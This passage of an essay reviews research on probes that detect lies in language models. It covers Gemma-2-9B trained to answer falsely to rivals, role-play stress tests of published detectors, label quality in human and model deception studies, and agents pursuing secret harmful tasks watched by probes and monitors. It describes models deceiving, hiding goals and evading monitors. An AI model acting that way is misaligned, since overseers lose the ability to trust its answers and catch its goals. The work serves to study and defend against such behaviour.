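Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the model's last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit could still be decoded from them.

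The mixed probes were trained on about 700 examples, including labelled rival trials, and the other probes on about 350. The experiment therefore shows that the information survived, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving.

Checking a probe on more honest examples doesn't solve the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the same prompt, but on the rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

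A score of 1.000 doesn't establish a belief either. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two queues. The mixed probe again read it perfectly, but only in deeper layers, and no model in that version deceived reliably. In the main game, pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful, so there is little sign that the model used this direction to choose its answer.

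The bank's engineer could easily make the same mistake by training the probe on conversations without a sales instruction. In those conversations, the true answer about a fee is always also the answer the bank wants.

### Lie detectors under role-play

Something similar seems to have happened to several published probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues released 8,916 answers from three models with *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). The models gave half the answers as an ordinary assistant and half in character as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if it fits the character. They use this definition because the user reads the same false claim whatever produced it.

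Most of the earlier probes did well at first, but a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt, because the true answers all came with the assistant's prompt and the false ones with a character's. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. The model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

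| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on true and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe did well on the characters but nearly always ranked a false answer that followed the prompt above a true one that went against it. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is more informative because the training data contained no such characters, although the true answer goes against the prompt in that test too. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie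 probe passed all three of the study's tests for confounders but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

How bad these scores are depends on the definition of lying. Every false answer in the set agrees with the character's beliefs and every true one contradicts them. By Jayabahu's arithmetic, the Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.328 when lying is defined by the assistant's beliefs becomes 0.672 when it is defined by the character's. Someone who thinks a model in character takes on the character's beliefs could therefore regard the probe as moderately successful. The data can't show which definition is right, but a bank that wants to protect customers from false claims has good reason to prefer the one von Klinski and colleagues chose.

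### What research on human lies adds

Researchers can control what a person knows by showing them an object and asking them to describe it falsely, but few studies of human deception use labels this reliable. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that detects human lies from text in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that could be fully verified.

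Detection accuracy varied with the quality of the labels. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Loconte and colleagues predict an accuracy of 82.2% when the labels are verifiable, 87.9% when researchers told people to lie or be truthful but nobody could check their statements, and 77.0% when the labels are inferred from something like a court's decision. Liars and truth-tellers may differ more clearly when they are following instructions than they do in real life, while inferred labels are more often wrong. A poor standard can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

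These are associations between studies that differ in many ways. For labels based on very weak evidence, such as people's impressions, the predicted accuracy is 69.4 points lower than for verifiable labels. But nearly all the weakly supported labels came from one type of online data, so the analysis can't separate the effect of weak evidence from the effect of the data type. A quarter of the reports used hotel reviews, with real ones taken from a travel site and fake ones written by paid workers, so these labels were also based on how the items were made.

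Studies of prompted lies in language models resemble the human studies that rely on instructions, though the labelling is often stricter. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies, counts a model told to deceive as lying only if it gets wrong something it otherwise gets right. The labels can still be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck another part of the collection, in which models face pressure not to help with harmful requests. The checking model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels.

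### A useful alarm or a certificate

Whether these problems make a lie detector useless depends on what it is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. On the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools and only has to help find bad behaviour, so it may respond to something that merely tends to accompany lying. On the strong hope, it has to support confident claims about belief, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain hidden goal.

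Behavioural labels can test the weak hope. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one. A judge model marked the steps that served the secret task. This labelling doesn't require a view about what the agent believed. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The judge may make mistakes, but people can find them by reading the logs.

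The argument for stopping there is that harm is what matters, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would miss that goal.

The argument for wanting more than behavioural evidence is that a limited test may reveal too little. One dangerous action could be a one-off mistake, whereas evidence of a concealed goal would be a reason to expect further attempts. Cooney and colleagues suspect that the most dangerous models would have to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without being caught.

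No current standard can certify the strong claim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and a detector with 95% specificity raises no alarm. For that result to lower the chance to 5%, the detector needs a sensitivity of at least 80% to the way this model would lie. Tests on the model organisms measure sensitivity to lies that researchers planted and then found by another method. Nobody has a set of confirmed lies from a capable model that developed a hidden goal by itself, so nobody can say whether the detector would be as sensitive to those.

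The weak hope is therefore the better basis for using these detectors now, and the October 2026 results make it look more realistic than the June results did. The bank can also use a label that doesn't depend on what the assistant believes. If the engineer puts the fee schedule into every prompt, anyone can read the conversation and check whether the assistant contradicted the schedule by denying the fee. This wouldn't establish whether the assistant was lying, playing a salesman or repeating a habit, but the bank would have to correct the answer in each case.
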